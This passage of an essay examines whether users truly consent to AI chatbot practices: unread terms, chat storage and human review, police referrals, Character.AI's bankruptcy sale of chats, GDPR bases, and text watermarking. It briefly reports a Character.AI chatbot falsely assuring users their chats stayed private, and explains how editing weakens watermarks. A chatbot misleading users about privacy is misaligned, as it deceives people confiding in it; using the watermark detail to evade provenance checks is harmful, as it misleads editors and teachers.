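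AI companies' policies are harder to read than the ones people were already struggling with. Tao and colleagues scored them with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which converts sentence and word length into a year of American schooling. The median in 2025 was 15.7, equivalent to the later years of a university degree, compared with 13.2 for ordinary software policies in 2019. About three quarters of the sentences had at least one vague word, such as "might" or "sometimes". Readability scores are only indirect evidence about readers, but Waldman (2018) cites a study in which Reidenberg and colleagues concluded that ambiguous wording prevents typical privacy policies from giving the public effective notice.

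Even careful readers can disagree about what terms of service say. For *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), two people separately read the November 2025 terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat. They used a checklist of 59 questions and were told to record only what the text stated. In 57 cases one reader recorded information that the other had not, and in 29 the two recorded different information. A colleague with experience of legal terms had to settle these differences. Finding the documents also took work, as the link to Copilot's terms led to a marketing page on several devices and browsers.

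People can also understand a clause without knowing what might result from agreeing to it. Researchers use the term "privacy paradox" for people saying they care about privacy and then giving their data away. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, rejects the label after an online field experiment and attributes the behaviour to structural uncertainty about risk. If that is right, giving data away is poor evidence that people don't care about privacy and so lose little by not reading notices. Cofone's explanation would also weaken the argument that skipping the terms is a reasonable risk.

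Better drafting can't remove some of this uncertainty. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum, who study the ethics of data, argue that analysing very large data sets is valuable because it turns up things nobody was looking for. A company collecting the data therefore can't yet say what it will learn or how it will use the results, so an honest notice has to be vague. They also argue that a notice short enough to read has to leave out the details that matter.

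Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) note in *From Clicks to Consensus* that companies have trained generative AI models on data they had already collected, and that consent notices work only for uses people can be told about when they consent. A photographer who accepted a website's terms in 2012, for example, could not have given informed consent for their photos to train an image generator.

### Readers who understand and cannot act

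Cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask visitors to accept tracking files, are a useful test because the choice is simple. In 2020 Nouwens and colleagues examined banner designs from 680 of the most visited websites in the UK and judged that fewer than one in eight met minimal requirements drawn from European law. They then showed different designs to 40 people in a field experiment. Removing the opt-out button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, presumably because refusing took more clicks and not because people's views about tracking had changed.

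Forty people is a small sample. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) repeats an earlier warning that many banner experiments share this problem and rely on subjects who already press "accept" out of habit. Still, *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026) reports that design practices such as pre-ticked boxes, hidden ways to refuse and banners that disregard the visitor's choice persist years after researchers first documented them.

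Chat products sometimes let people refuse particular uses of their data, as banners do, but few chat users opt out. Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 211 chatbot users in which 7% had opted out of having their data used for training, and many misunderstood what opting out or deleting would do. Some of those who hadn't opted out may have been content with this use of their data, and people tend to leave default settings unchanged.

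Users usually can't opt out of filters, and knowing the rules may not help them follow them. In all six sets of terms that Pandit and colleagues examined, users bear sole responsibility for what they type and what the model produces, and the company may suspend their account if either breaks the rules. None of the companies explained which violations lead to suspension and which end the contract. They also reserved the right to change the service without notice. A student who has read and understood these terms still can't tell whether a question about web servers is safe to ask.

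Unread terms can also harm people later, when they want to complain. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) reports four studies of people who discover after signing that a seller has deceived them. Clauses they had never read had a significant detrimental effect on them at that point.

### Can a careful few protect everyone else?

The economic defence of unread terms assumes only that a minority of shoppers are careful and that sellers need their business. Lawyers and economists call these shoppers the "informed minority", and Bakos and colleagues tested whether there were enough of them.

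Suppose a program sells for a price *p*, and decent terms cost the seller an extra amount *c* per copy. A fraction *f* of buyers read the terms and buy only if they are decent, while everyone else buys anyway. Supplying one more copy of a program costs very little, so other costs can be left out. For each potential buyer, the seller earns *p* − *c* with decent terms and (1 − *f*) × *p* with bad ones. Decent terms therefore pay only if

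*p* − *c* ≥ (1 − *f*) × *p*, which simplifies to *f* ≥ *c* / *p*.

Bakos and colleagues estimated *c* using technical support, one of the more important terms in a software licence. Companies that sold a year's support separately typically charged about a quarter of the program's price for it, and the researchers took 20% as a reasonable figure for its cost. On that assumption, a fifth of buyers would have to read the licence for sellers to offer support, but the share they observed was around 0.1%, which is 200 times too small. Sellers would offer a decent term for the sake of these few readers only if it cost less than about 0.17% of the price.

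Shoppers might instead have got the information second-hand, so the researchers checked visits to 25 popular sites with consumer news and product reviews. In 148,552 visits to the software companies, they found three shoppers who had looked at pages about licence terms on those 25 sites.

The theory also assumes that sellers cannot tell readers from non-readers and that both groups want the same things. AI companies already set different limits for different accounts, so they could in principle accommodate customers who complain without changing the service for everyone else. The people who study a chatbot's terms most closely may not want what other users want. A security researcher may want looser filters, and a parent tighter ones. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Muir and colleagues (2026) found substantial differences between the terms of five large providers, so shoppers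 would have something to compare if they looked.

Bakos and colleagues noted that they had ruled out only one mechanism. A company that mistreats its customers may still fear for its reputation, which a few readers with a large audience can damage. If public criticism is why Anthropic so quickly replaced the safeguard that silently weakened Claude Fable 5's answers, a few expert readers of the system card did more than thousands of ordinary shoppers could have done. Those readers could criticize the practice only because Anthropic had described it there.

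Kyi and colleagues propose "consent assemblies", groups of randomly selected people who would hear from the interested parties, deliberate, and decide for everyone affected whether and on what conditions to allow a use of data. This would get round the problem that people don't read terms, because members would have time and help that users don't have at a sign-up screen. Assemblies are only a design proposal so far, and a person who disagreed with an assembly's decision would not have consented in the ordinary sense.

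### Would a better notice help?

In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) experimentally tested the best-practice techniques that lawmakers and interest groups had developed for explaining how firms use personal data, along with warning boxes for the facts that people would least expect. They report, in a passage reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), that none of the techniques left people better informed or changed their behaviour. Ben-Shahar had already co-written a book on the failure of mandated disclosure, and the two expected this result. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, they circulated a draft before collecting any data because they worried that readers would distrust a result that matched their expectations.

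Plain language seems to help people who stop to read. *Signed, Sealed,... Confused* (2025) asked participants to rate the clarity of short, simple statements of what a policy allows, and more than 72% of the ratings were 7 or higher. "The service has a no refund policy" averaged 9.67. A statement that the service claimed to comply with GDPR, Europe's data protection law, averaged 2.67, presumably because many people did not know what that involved. These ratings measure how clear the statements seemed to people who had agreed to read them, and someone trying to join a social network or ask a chatbot a question is in a different position.

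Other reformers would stop asking people to read the whole document. *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes that sellers could enforce an unexpected and unfavourable term only if they had put it in a standard warning box, with the most important terms first. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's result with warning boxes counts against this. But sellers would have to leave out anything that customers already expected, so a box would be rare enough to notice, which may not have been true of the boxes in that study.

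A video notice would spare people the difficult prose, but it would still take time to watch. Of the 112 older adults who chose to open NameDrop's privacy policy, 99 left it within two minutes. Unless a video held people's attention much better than the text did, nearly nine in ten of those who chose to open a two-minute notice would leave before it ended.

The most promising new idea is to have language models explain policies to ordinary people. *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025) explores this approach, and Tao and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both offer AI-assisted ways to search their own documents. A chatbot can summarise a graduate-level policy in a few plain sentences and answer follow-up questions, which removes much of the difficulty of reading and understanding it. However, users still have to think to ask, and the chatbot can explain a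 company's practices only as far as the company has described them.

### From software licences to chat products

People who skip software licences have no obvious reason to study a chatbot's terms, which are harder to read and change often, but they may have more to lose by skipping the chatbot's terms. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) points out that AI providers can use fine print to settle legal questions that are still disputed, such as who owns a model's output and who is liable when it infringes copyright.

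The reading studies are less informative about behaviours that show on the screen, because they measure only one way of learning about a practice. A Claude user who sees a notice that a different model has answered knows about fallbacks without having read the terms, and millions of people may have heard about chatbot filters from the news or from friends. Low readership is better evidence that users don't know about logging and watermarks, because users see little or no sign of them.

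These studies understate the problem, because in all of them the information was in the document for anyone who looked. All six AI companies whose terms Pandit and colleagues examined mentioned automated filtering, but none described its methods. Claude's terms listed degraded service as a possible consequence of breaking the rules, without an explanation of what that meant. Even if the student with the web server question had been the one person in a thousand who reads everything, and had understood it all, they would have known before signing up that filters existed, but not what sets them off or what a degraded answer looks like. When a company leaves a practice out of its documents altogether, even a careful reader cannot learn of it from them.

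## Do users agree to having their conversations stored, reviewed and passed on?

Users see almost no sign that their conversations are being logged while they chat. Most would expect a company to keep chats they can reopen later. Fewer would expect it to keep chats they have deleted, show chats to contractors, or give them to the police or to a buyer of the company. If companies want to justify all of these uses by consent, users' agreement at sign-up has to cover all of them.

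### What the companies keep, and who reads it

OpenAI and Anthropic explain their rules on help pages. For Google and Meta, the table below relies on *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which compared the policies of six American developers. Most of the policies it compared were the May 2025 versions, so Google's and Meta's may have changed since.

| Company | How long it keeps ordinary chats | Who may read them | Flagged or reviewed chats |
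|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Reviewers who help improve models; a safety team | Safety team may ban the user or alert the police; storage can last longer for legal or security reasons |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years if the user allows training | Policy unclear on human review for training | Up to two years for the chat, seven for its risk scores |
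| Google | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 or 36 | Human reviewers | Three years for chats a person has reviewed, detached from the account |
| Meta | As long as Meta needs them | Contract workers, according to press interviews | No fixed period |

Even the modes that sound most private involve some storage. ChatGPT's temporary chats don't appear in the user's history and aren't used for training, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

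King and colleagues read 28 documents and concluded that all six developers appear to train their models on users' chats by default. Anthropic had switched that year from asking users first to letting them opt out. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in the chat window because its privacy policy did not mention AI training. Four of the six developers appear to include children's chats. The developers generally leave business customers' chats out of training by default, while individual users have to opt out in a settings menu.

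The researchers also concluded that every developer appears to keep some chat data indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks. However, their table lists indefinite storage only for Amazon, Meta and OpenAI. The difference probably comes from exceptions, since a company can delete most chats on schedule and still keep some indefinitely.

These rules were hard to find. King and colleagues needed six documents to work out OpenAI's practices, and for nearly every company they found practices described in a help page or product notice but left out of the main privacy policy. Even the few users who read the one document linked beside the sign-up button would have missed some of what the company does.

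Google and OpenAI both warn users not to type anything they would not want a reviewer to see. The warning is honest, but it fits poorly with a product that people consult about their illnesses and marriages. Removing names does not solve the privacy problem, because a long conversation may still reveal someone's job, town and diagnosis. Contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifying details, and the reporters identified at least one person from the material.

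### What users believe

Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2018) found, in surveys of Americans from 2003 to 2015, that many people took the mere existence of a privacy policy to mean that the company would not share their data without permission. Someone who believes this will find the link beside the sign-up button reassuring and have even less reason to open it. Chatbot users have other misconceptions, such as those about deletion in the survey that Tao and colleagues cite.

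Few people use the legal rights they have over their data. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 751,976 deletion requests from users around the world in 2024. Even if ChatGPT had only 100 million users that year, fewer than one in a hundred made such a request. Some of the others may have been content and some may not have known that they could ask, but the figure doesn't show how many were in each group.

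Some users hold false beliefs about privacy because the product itself misled them. Users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, typically spend two hours a day on it. Lawyers at the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, noted in a court filing that when users asked whether their conversations were private, the chatbot said it would share nothing "without your explicit permission" (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). Two consumer groups got a similar promise when they tested a "therapist" character (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

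A language model produces such replies because they suit the character it is playing, which can happen without anyone at the company intending a lie. But these users asked the right question before confiding anything, which is more than the law expects of them. A patient who asks about a risk and is falsely reassured has not consented to that risk, even if the consent form mentions it. Likewise, a user who asks a chatbot about privacy and believes a false answer has not consented to having their conversations stored, reviewed or passed on.

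### When a court stops the deletions

In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted, because they were possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it must keep them for legal or security reasons. The order applied to ordinary users' chats until September 2025. OpenAI told these users that the order did not change whether the company could train on their chats.

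Even users who tried to work out the consequences of the order were partly guessing. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *How Long Does ChatGPT Remember My Data?*, one participant explained that deleting a chat now only cleared it from the user's own view, and guessed that OpenAI was keeping temporary chats too. Another asked what had happened to chats deleted in the weeks before the order.

A careful reader of OpenAI's policy could have learned that a legal demand might delay the deletion of chats. They would probably have imagined a demand about their own chats, in a police investigation or a divorce. They would have struggled to foresee that a newspaper's lawsuit over training data would suspend deletion for everyone.

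OpenAI did not necessarily wrong its users by obeying the court order, which would have bound it even if every user had refused consent. The people whose chats were at stake were not parties to the case. OpenAI could control only the accuracy of its promise to users. A company can keep a promise to delete chats within 30 days only while no court orders otherwise.

### When a threatening chat goes to the police

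OpenAI sends conversations in which users plan to harm others to a small team of reviewers, who can ban accounts and may refer an imminent threat to the police, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged an account whose user had described scenes of gun violence. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees looked at it. The company banned the account but did not tell the police, later explaining to the Canadian government that it had seen no "credible and imminent planning".

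In February 2026 the same person killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Shankar (2026) reported that the killer had opened a second ChatGPT account in the meantime. OpenAI then adopted its current, more flexible criteria for reporting accounts. Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, said that the company would have reported the account under the new rules, according to The Decoder.

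Almost everyone will think the new threshold better than the old one in this case, but it complicates consent. A person who signed up in 2024 accepted a service that reported few chats and now uses one that reports more. The lower threshold also leads to more reports about people who mean no harm, such as a novelist working on a murder scene or a teenager raging about a teacher.

Van Dort argues for a legal framework for reporting serious online threats. Legislators would set the threshold for reporting in public, so users could at least find out what it was. Users would still not be consenting to it, but a public rule does not need each person's consent, just as speed cameras do not need each driver's.

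### When a bankrupt company sells the chats

Companies can also sell users' chats. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, after lawsuits from families who blamed its chatbots for suicides and other harm, and put its platform up for sale. The sale included conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). It also included internet addresses and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged.

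The first bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. Its founders had registered it in Delaware on 13 November, the day before Character.AI chose its $10 million bid to open the auction. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes how Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. The judge let the bid stand on condition that the backer be named. It was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

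The contract shows that the parties meant to rely little on users' agreement. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) quotes its condition that the court approve the transfer "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character.AI's promises in the contract about privacy and age checks lapsed at closing, and the buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules for the period afterwards. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) also reports finding nothing in the contract that restricts how the buyer could use or transfer the information.

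Forty-two attorneys general asked the court to reject these terms. They pointed out that Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The same policy allowed the company to transfer personal information if someone bought the business. The US Trustee called the policy ambiguous and noted that the company had updated it on 1 July, while already looking for a buyer.

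Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says the chats will transfer so that users can keep using their accounts and characters, and that the deal excludes the accounts of under-18s. The deal could still include a child's account if the child gave a false age and the company's age checks missed it. The sale needs the court's approval, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December 2026.

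The company's argument about continuity supports a transfer only to a buyer who keeps the old promises. Someone who has talked to the same character for two years probably wants the conversation to survive the bankruptcy, and a buyer can't run the service without the records. But users accepted a relationship with one company under its rules, and the November contract would have given the buyer their chats without those rules.

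Llewellyn's idea of blanket assent gives a similar result. People who never read the terms are bound by an ordinary clause on selling the business, but not by one that lets an unknown buyer do as it likes with their conversations with a "therapist", especially when the seller has written elsewhere that it does not sell personal information.

Asking users separately at the time of the sale would come much closer to consent, because by then they would know who the buyer was and what it planned. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whom Smalley interviewed, argues that customers should at least have to opt in before their data goes to a buyer. Many would never answer, so the creditors would get less money and some users would lose histories they wanted to keep, but these drawbacks don't show that users who stay silent have agreed.

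Courts had already faced the problem with genetic data. According to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *In re 23andMe Holding Co*, the DNA-testing company 23andMe had about 13 million customers when it went bankrupt in 2025, and it proposed a sale to a non-profit corporation headed by its co-founder. More than 80% of the customers had separately chosen to join its medical research. Unlike Character.AI's users, they had at least made one distinct decision about a use of their data besides the service itself.

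### Why a company in Europe may never ask

American privacy law relies on notice. California's law, the broadest of any state's, lets companies collect personal information but requires them to describe what they do with it. It also gives residents the right to see and delete their data and to opt out of its sale. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, requires a company to have a legal basis before it processes any personal data.

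Consent is one of six such bases. Under Article 4, it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must give it by a clear positive act, so a pre-ticked box does not count. Article 7 requires the company to be able to prove the consent and to keep the request separate from other matters. People must be able to withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it. If a company refuses to provide a service unless the customer also consents to something the service does not need, the consent is probably not free.

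Ticking a box beside "I agree to the Terms and have read the Privacy Policy" would fail most of these requirements. It bundles many purposes, and the user cannot refuse one and accept the rest. So a company that wants to store, scan and learn from chats usually looks for another legal basis.

One possible basis is contract, which lets a company process data when it has to do so to provide what the customer signed up for. This easily covers storing a chat so that the user can reopen it, but not training next year's model on the chat, since the company could answer the user's question without that training.

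The other is "legitimate interests". To rely on it, the company must show that it has a lawful interest, such as preventing abuse or improving its product, that it needs the data for that purpose, and that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. Users don't have to agree first, but they can object afterwards, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue.

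Companies have practical reasons to rely on legal grounds other than consent. Users can withdraw consent at any time, and if a company asked for it separately, many would refuse and even more would not respond. For security work, asking would defeat the purpose. But these other grounds have limits. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Meta's reasons for combining data on Facebook users without their consent. It doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh users' interests when they could not reasonably expect the processing, particularly if the user was a child. People also often tell chatbots about their health. Health data and other sensitive categories fall under Article 9 of the GDPR, which does not list contract or legitimate interests among its exceptions.

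So a student in Berlin who ticks the box may not have consented to logging in the legal sense, because the company was not relying on consent. In one way this is more honest than the American arrangement, because the company has to defend the practice on its merits and a regulator can reject the defence. But the company first decides for itself whether the practice is justified, and users can object only to practices they know about.

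### Could users refuse safety monitoring?

The best case for storing and scanning chats without permission has nothing to do with what users accepted. It runs like this:

1. Some users will plan to hurt people who have never used the product and have agreed to nothing.
2. Scanning chats, and having a person check the alarming ones, sometimes reveals such plans.
3. If users could refuse, those with something to hide would be the first to do so.
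4. So monitoring that users could refuse would fail to protect the people it is for.
5. So a company may monitor for serious threats without each user's consent.

The third step is hard to dispute, but the second is less certain than it looks. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the scan worked and employees read the chats, but the company misjudged them, and the ban did not keep the killer off ChatGPT. Determined people can also switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company monitors their chats.

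Monitoring also mostly affects people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. A system that flags 90 of those 100, and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users, will flag about 10,090 people, of whom fewer than 1% are planning an attack. Human reviewers can clear most of those wrongly flagged, but only by reading their conversations. Some people will guess this and stop telling chatbots or other people about their violent or suicidal thoughts.

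These drawbacks are more relevant to how a company monitors conversations than to whether it may do so. Psychotherapists face a similar conflict. Since a 1976 California ruling in a case about the murder of a student, Tatiana Tarasoff, many American states have required or allowed therapists to break confidentiality when a patient threatens someone. Patients can't opt out of this, and therapists normally explain it at the first session. The explanation lets patients decide what to say, though it doesn't mean they have agreed to the exception.

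A chat company could do the same in a sentence on the first screen, without revealing anything that helps an attacker evade the scan. The argument from third parties would then support the scan, a trained reviewer for serious cases and a call to the police when someone is in danger. It does not support using the same conversation as training data or including it in a sale, since neither protects the person under threat. It also supports storage only for as long as a record might help prevent harm, so a company that keeps a risk score for seven years should be able to explain how keeping it for the last few of those years serves that purpose.

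## Can users consent to watermarks in the text they receive?

A company could check whether its model wrote a certain essay by storing every answer and searching the archive for a match. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, point out that this raises privacy concerns, since the company would have to keep everyone's conversations. A watermark lets the company identify the essay without an archive, because the evidence is in the wording. But that evidence stays in the text wherever the user takes it, and the user cannot see it.

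### How a secret key chooses words

Dathathri and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, designed a method called SynthID-Text, and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude. Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but whole words are enough to show the idea. A simplified version with a single round works like this:

1. The model works out how likely each possible next word is, just as it would without a watermark.
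2. The software draws two candidate words at random, according to those likelihoods. The same word can come up twice.
3. A scrambling function combines the secret key with the four preceding words and gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1. Without the key, the scores look like coin tosses.
4. The candidate with the higher score goes into the text. If the scores are equal, the software picks one at random.

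The scores change whenever the preceding words change, so a word that scores 1 in one sentence may score 0 in the next. Over many sentences, the model uses each word about as often as it would without the watermark. Anyone with the key can repeat the third step for every word of a finished text and average the scores, without the model.

Suppose the two draws produce the same word 80% of the time. That word scores 0.50 on average. In the other 20% of cases, the higher-scoring word wins, and it scores 0 only if both words do. This happens one time in four, so the winner averages 0.75. The average for the whole text is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55, compared with 0.50 for text written without the key.

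Whether a detector can pick up a gap of 0.05 depends on the text's length. In unmarked text, the average of *n* scores typically differs from 0.50 by 0.5/√*n*, or one standard deviation.

- For 400 words, that is 0.5/20 = 0.025, so the gap is 2 standard deviations.
- For 1,600 words, it is 0.5/40 = 0.0125, so the gap is 4 standard deviations.

To accuse no more than 1% of innocent students, a school would set its threshold at about 2.3 standard deviations. In this example, it would catch a little over a third of the watermarked 400-word essays and about 95% of the watermarked 1,600-word ones.

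The real system needs fewer words because it usually runs 30 rounds, each with its own secret scores. With three rounds, for example, eight candidates meet in four pairs, the four winners meet in two pairs, and the last two compete for the place in the text. Each word gives the detector several scores instead of one, although later rounds add less because the earlier ones have left less to choose between.

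Some texts leave little room for a watermark. After "2 + 2 =", the two draws will almost always be the same, so the key will rarely affect the output. Anthropic says that factual passages and computer code therefore carry less of a watermark than other writing.

Editing weakens the mark more than the number of changed words suggests, because the detector can recover the original score for a word only if that word and the four before it are unchanged. If someone changes one word in ten at random, about 59% of the scores survive (0.9 to the fifth power). If they change one in four, about 24% survive, and the signal in the 400-word essay falls from 2 standard deviations to about half of one. Text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread can also escape detection, because Claude chose just a handful of the words.

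### What Google tested on its users

Before Google began watermarking the text of its chatbot Gemini, Dathathri and colleagues ran a live experiment that sent a random share of users' queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one. Across about 20 million answers, the thumbs-up rates of the two models differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%. Both differences slightly favoured the watermarked model and were well within chance. In a smaller controlled study, raters compared watermarked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference.

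This is good evidence that people lose nothing when they read a watermarked answer. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes answers to the same question somewhat less varied. But a thumbs-up in the chat window could not reflect harm that arises weeks later, when an editor or an employer runs the text through a detector. Claude's users would later complain about that harm.

Dathathri and colleagues don't mention telling users about the experiment or asking their permission. Google DeepMind (2024) explained its text watermark in a blog post in May 2024, as Gemini's rollout began, but a Gemini user would have had to go looking for the post.

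Like Google, Facebook's researchers didn't ask users before their news feed experiment, but they altered what people read. Google changed only the source of its chatbot's random numbers, and few people have any expectation about where those come from. If consent is the waiver of a norm, it is hard to name a norm that Google broke by running the test. Consent becomes a harder question when the marked text leaves the chat, because people normally expect an essay they hand in to contain no hidden evidence of how they wrote it.

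### The Claude dispute

Claude's users got more notice than Gemini's had, and some were angry. In July 2026 Anthropic signed an EU code of practice on marking AI-generated content and announced that its new models would watermark their text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warned that communications staff who used Claude only to clean up, translate or format a press release could be adding an AI signature to it.

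In answers to users' questions published on 14 August, Anthropic said that the mark and its key contain nothing that would reveal the user, their organisation or their chats. Business Insider reported on the same day that users were cancelling their subscriptions over the watermark. Ubergizmo's *Claude AI faces wave of cancellations over new invisible watermark feature* (2026) reproduced a farewell to Claude on X in which one of these users called leaving "the right thing to do".

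Nobody has published how many users left over the watermark. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* found no evidence that Anthropic was losing customers in significant numbers. This doesn't show that the remaining users agreed to the watermark, because many may not have heard of it, and some may have disliked it but needed the product.

Anthropic says it watermarks all text from supported models, in every product and every country, and it describes no setting for turning the watermark off. It says the watermark applies worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to restrict it by region. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, asked why Anthropic couldn't do this, since the software adds the watermark as the model writes and needs no separately trained model. Someone replied that the EU's law covers Anthropic because it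 sells Claude in the EU and Claude's output may end up there.

In August, a dissatisfied customer outside the EU could still switch to ChatGPT, which did not yet watermark text. Switching to an older Claude model avoided the watermark only for a while. The law gave companies until 2 December to start marking the output of models launched before August, and Anthropic now lists 19 models with text watermarks, some as old as Claude Opus 3. A student who subscribed in the spring to use one of these models had the watermark added to a product they had already chosen.

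Even people who wrote about the watermark misunderstood it. The mark is in the words from the moment the model chooses them, but Ubergizmo reported that Anthropic attaches it only when someone copies text or code from the interface. A user who believed the report might retype an answer by hand to remove the watermark, but the retyped words would still carry it.

### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), the company describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations" and says that views on their responsible use are still developing.

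Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI planned to watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for eligible users in the EU over the following weeks, but did not say what makes a text eligible. The default stayed the same elsewhere. Developers who use OpenAI's models through the API can turn the watermark on in any country, but it is off by default. A business can therefore decide whether to watermark the text its product generates, and its users may never learn that it had a choice.

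OpenAI designed textGrain to keep more of the ordinary randomness in word choice. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) explain in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* that the key sorts the vocabulary into blocks and gives them random scores. The software then makes words from the favoured blocks more likely, within a set limit. In an older method, Gumbel-max, the key fully determines each word, so the same question tends to get the same answer every time.

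Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that this variety can make a watermark harder to detect in text that people have edited. When each next word is nearly certain, there are conditions under which a detector could find a Gumbel-max mark but no detector could find textGrain's. When the model has many plausible next words, the two methods have the same detection limit.

Rijo reports that in OpenAI's own tests on psychology texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics. When a quarter of the words were changed, detection fell to 17%.

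### A watermark where there isn't one

All these detection rates are based on the assumption that the detector wrongly flags only 1% of unmarked texts. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* on a dozen collections of text, using 1,000 randomly chosen keys and usually 10,000 passages from each collection.

Researchers tested SynthID-Text with the detector that they think Google probably uses, which sets its threshold from a sample of unwatermarked text. They used a collection of web pages as the sample. The detector performed as expected on other pages from the same collection, but it flagged more than a third of unwatermarked Python passages, on average across watermarking keys. Code repeats itself in ways that ordinary prose does not, so a threshold that suits one kind of text can be badly wrong for another.

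The problem with textGrain was milder. OpenAI has not released its detector, so Dao and colleagues rebuilt it from the company's technical report. Its false alarm rate averaged the intended 1% across all the keys. But on the worst collection, 4.5% of the keys had rates above 1.5%, and a few exceeded 2%. The guarantee holds for the average key, but a company uses one key for everything. Dao and colleagues give an extreme example in which nine keys in ten never flag a human writer and the tenth flags 10% of human writers, yet the average is still 1%.

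A much stricter threshold would mostly solve this for textGrain. When Dao and colleagues required far stronger evidence before flagging a text, none of the keys had the problem, and the detector still caught 99.9% of marked passages of 1,000 tokens, though it missed more of the short ones. This doesn't work for the SynthID detector they tested, because it has no guarantee to tighten. Google and Anthropic could have private detectors that do better.

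A watermark detector can raise a false alarm about someone who may never have used the product. If a programmer who has never used Claude writes code that sets off a detector for it, they have accepted no terms from Anthropic, and the accusation would be unfair even if every Claude user had consented to the watermark.

### Why users object

A Brazilian biologist might write a paper in Portuguese and ask Claude to translate it into English. The data and argument are the biologist's own, but Claude chose every English word, so the translation carries the full watermark. Anthropic says that a detected watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point, and that detection cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. A journal editor who gets a positive result might still conclude that Claude wrote the paper. Ubergizmo reported that software engineers similarly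 feared clients would doubt the authorship of code that Claude had only checked.

The biologist cannot find out whether the paper would test positive, even though some institutions can. Anthropic's free public tool checks files for a signed label, but only approved organisations, including law enforcement agencies, can use its text detector. OpenAI restricts its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. That is a sensible precaution, and an open detector would also let cheats reword a text until it tested negative.

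Being exposed as an AI user can harm even people who have broken no rule. In thirteen experiments reported in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), people trusted those who disclosed using AI less than those who did not. The biologist could at least choose how to word a disclosure, and could explain that the AI had only translated. According to BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool*, OpenAI feared in 2024 that an earlier text watermark it was working on could stigmatise non-native English speakers.

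### Why the user may have no veto

The strongest reply to these objections is that a watermark is there for whoever reads the text later. An editor or a teacher has an interest in knowing whether a machine produced a text, and someone who wants to mislead them has no right to the software company's help. As with safety monitoring, people with something to hide would be the most likely to refuse. The user gives up little, since the watermark doesn't make the answer worse or identify who asked for it.

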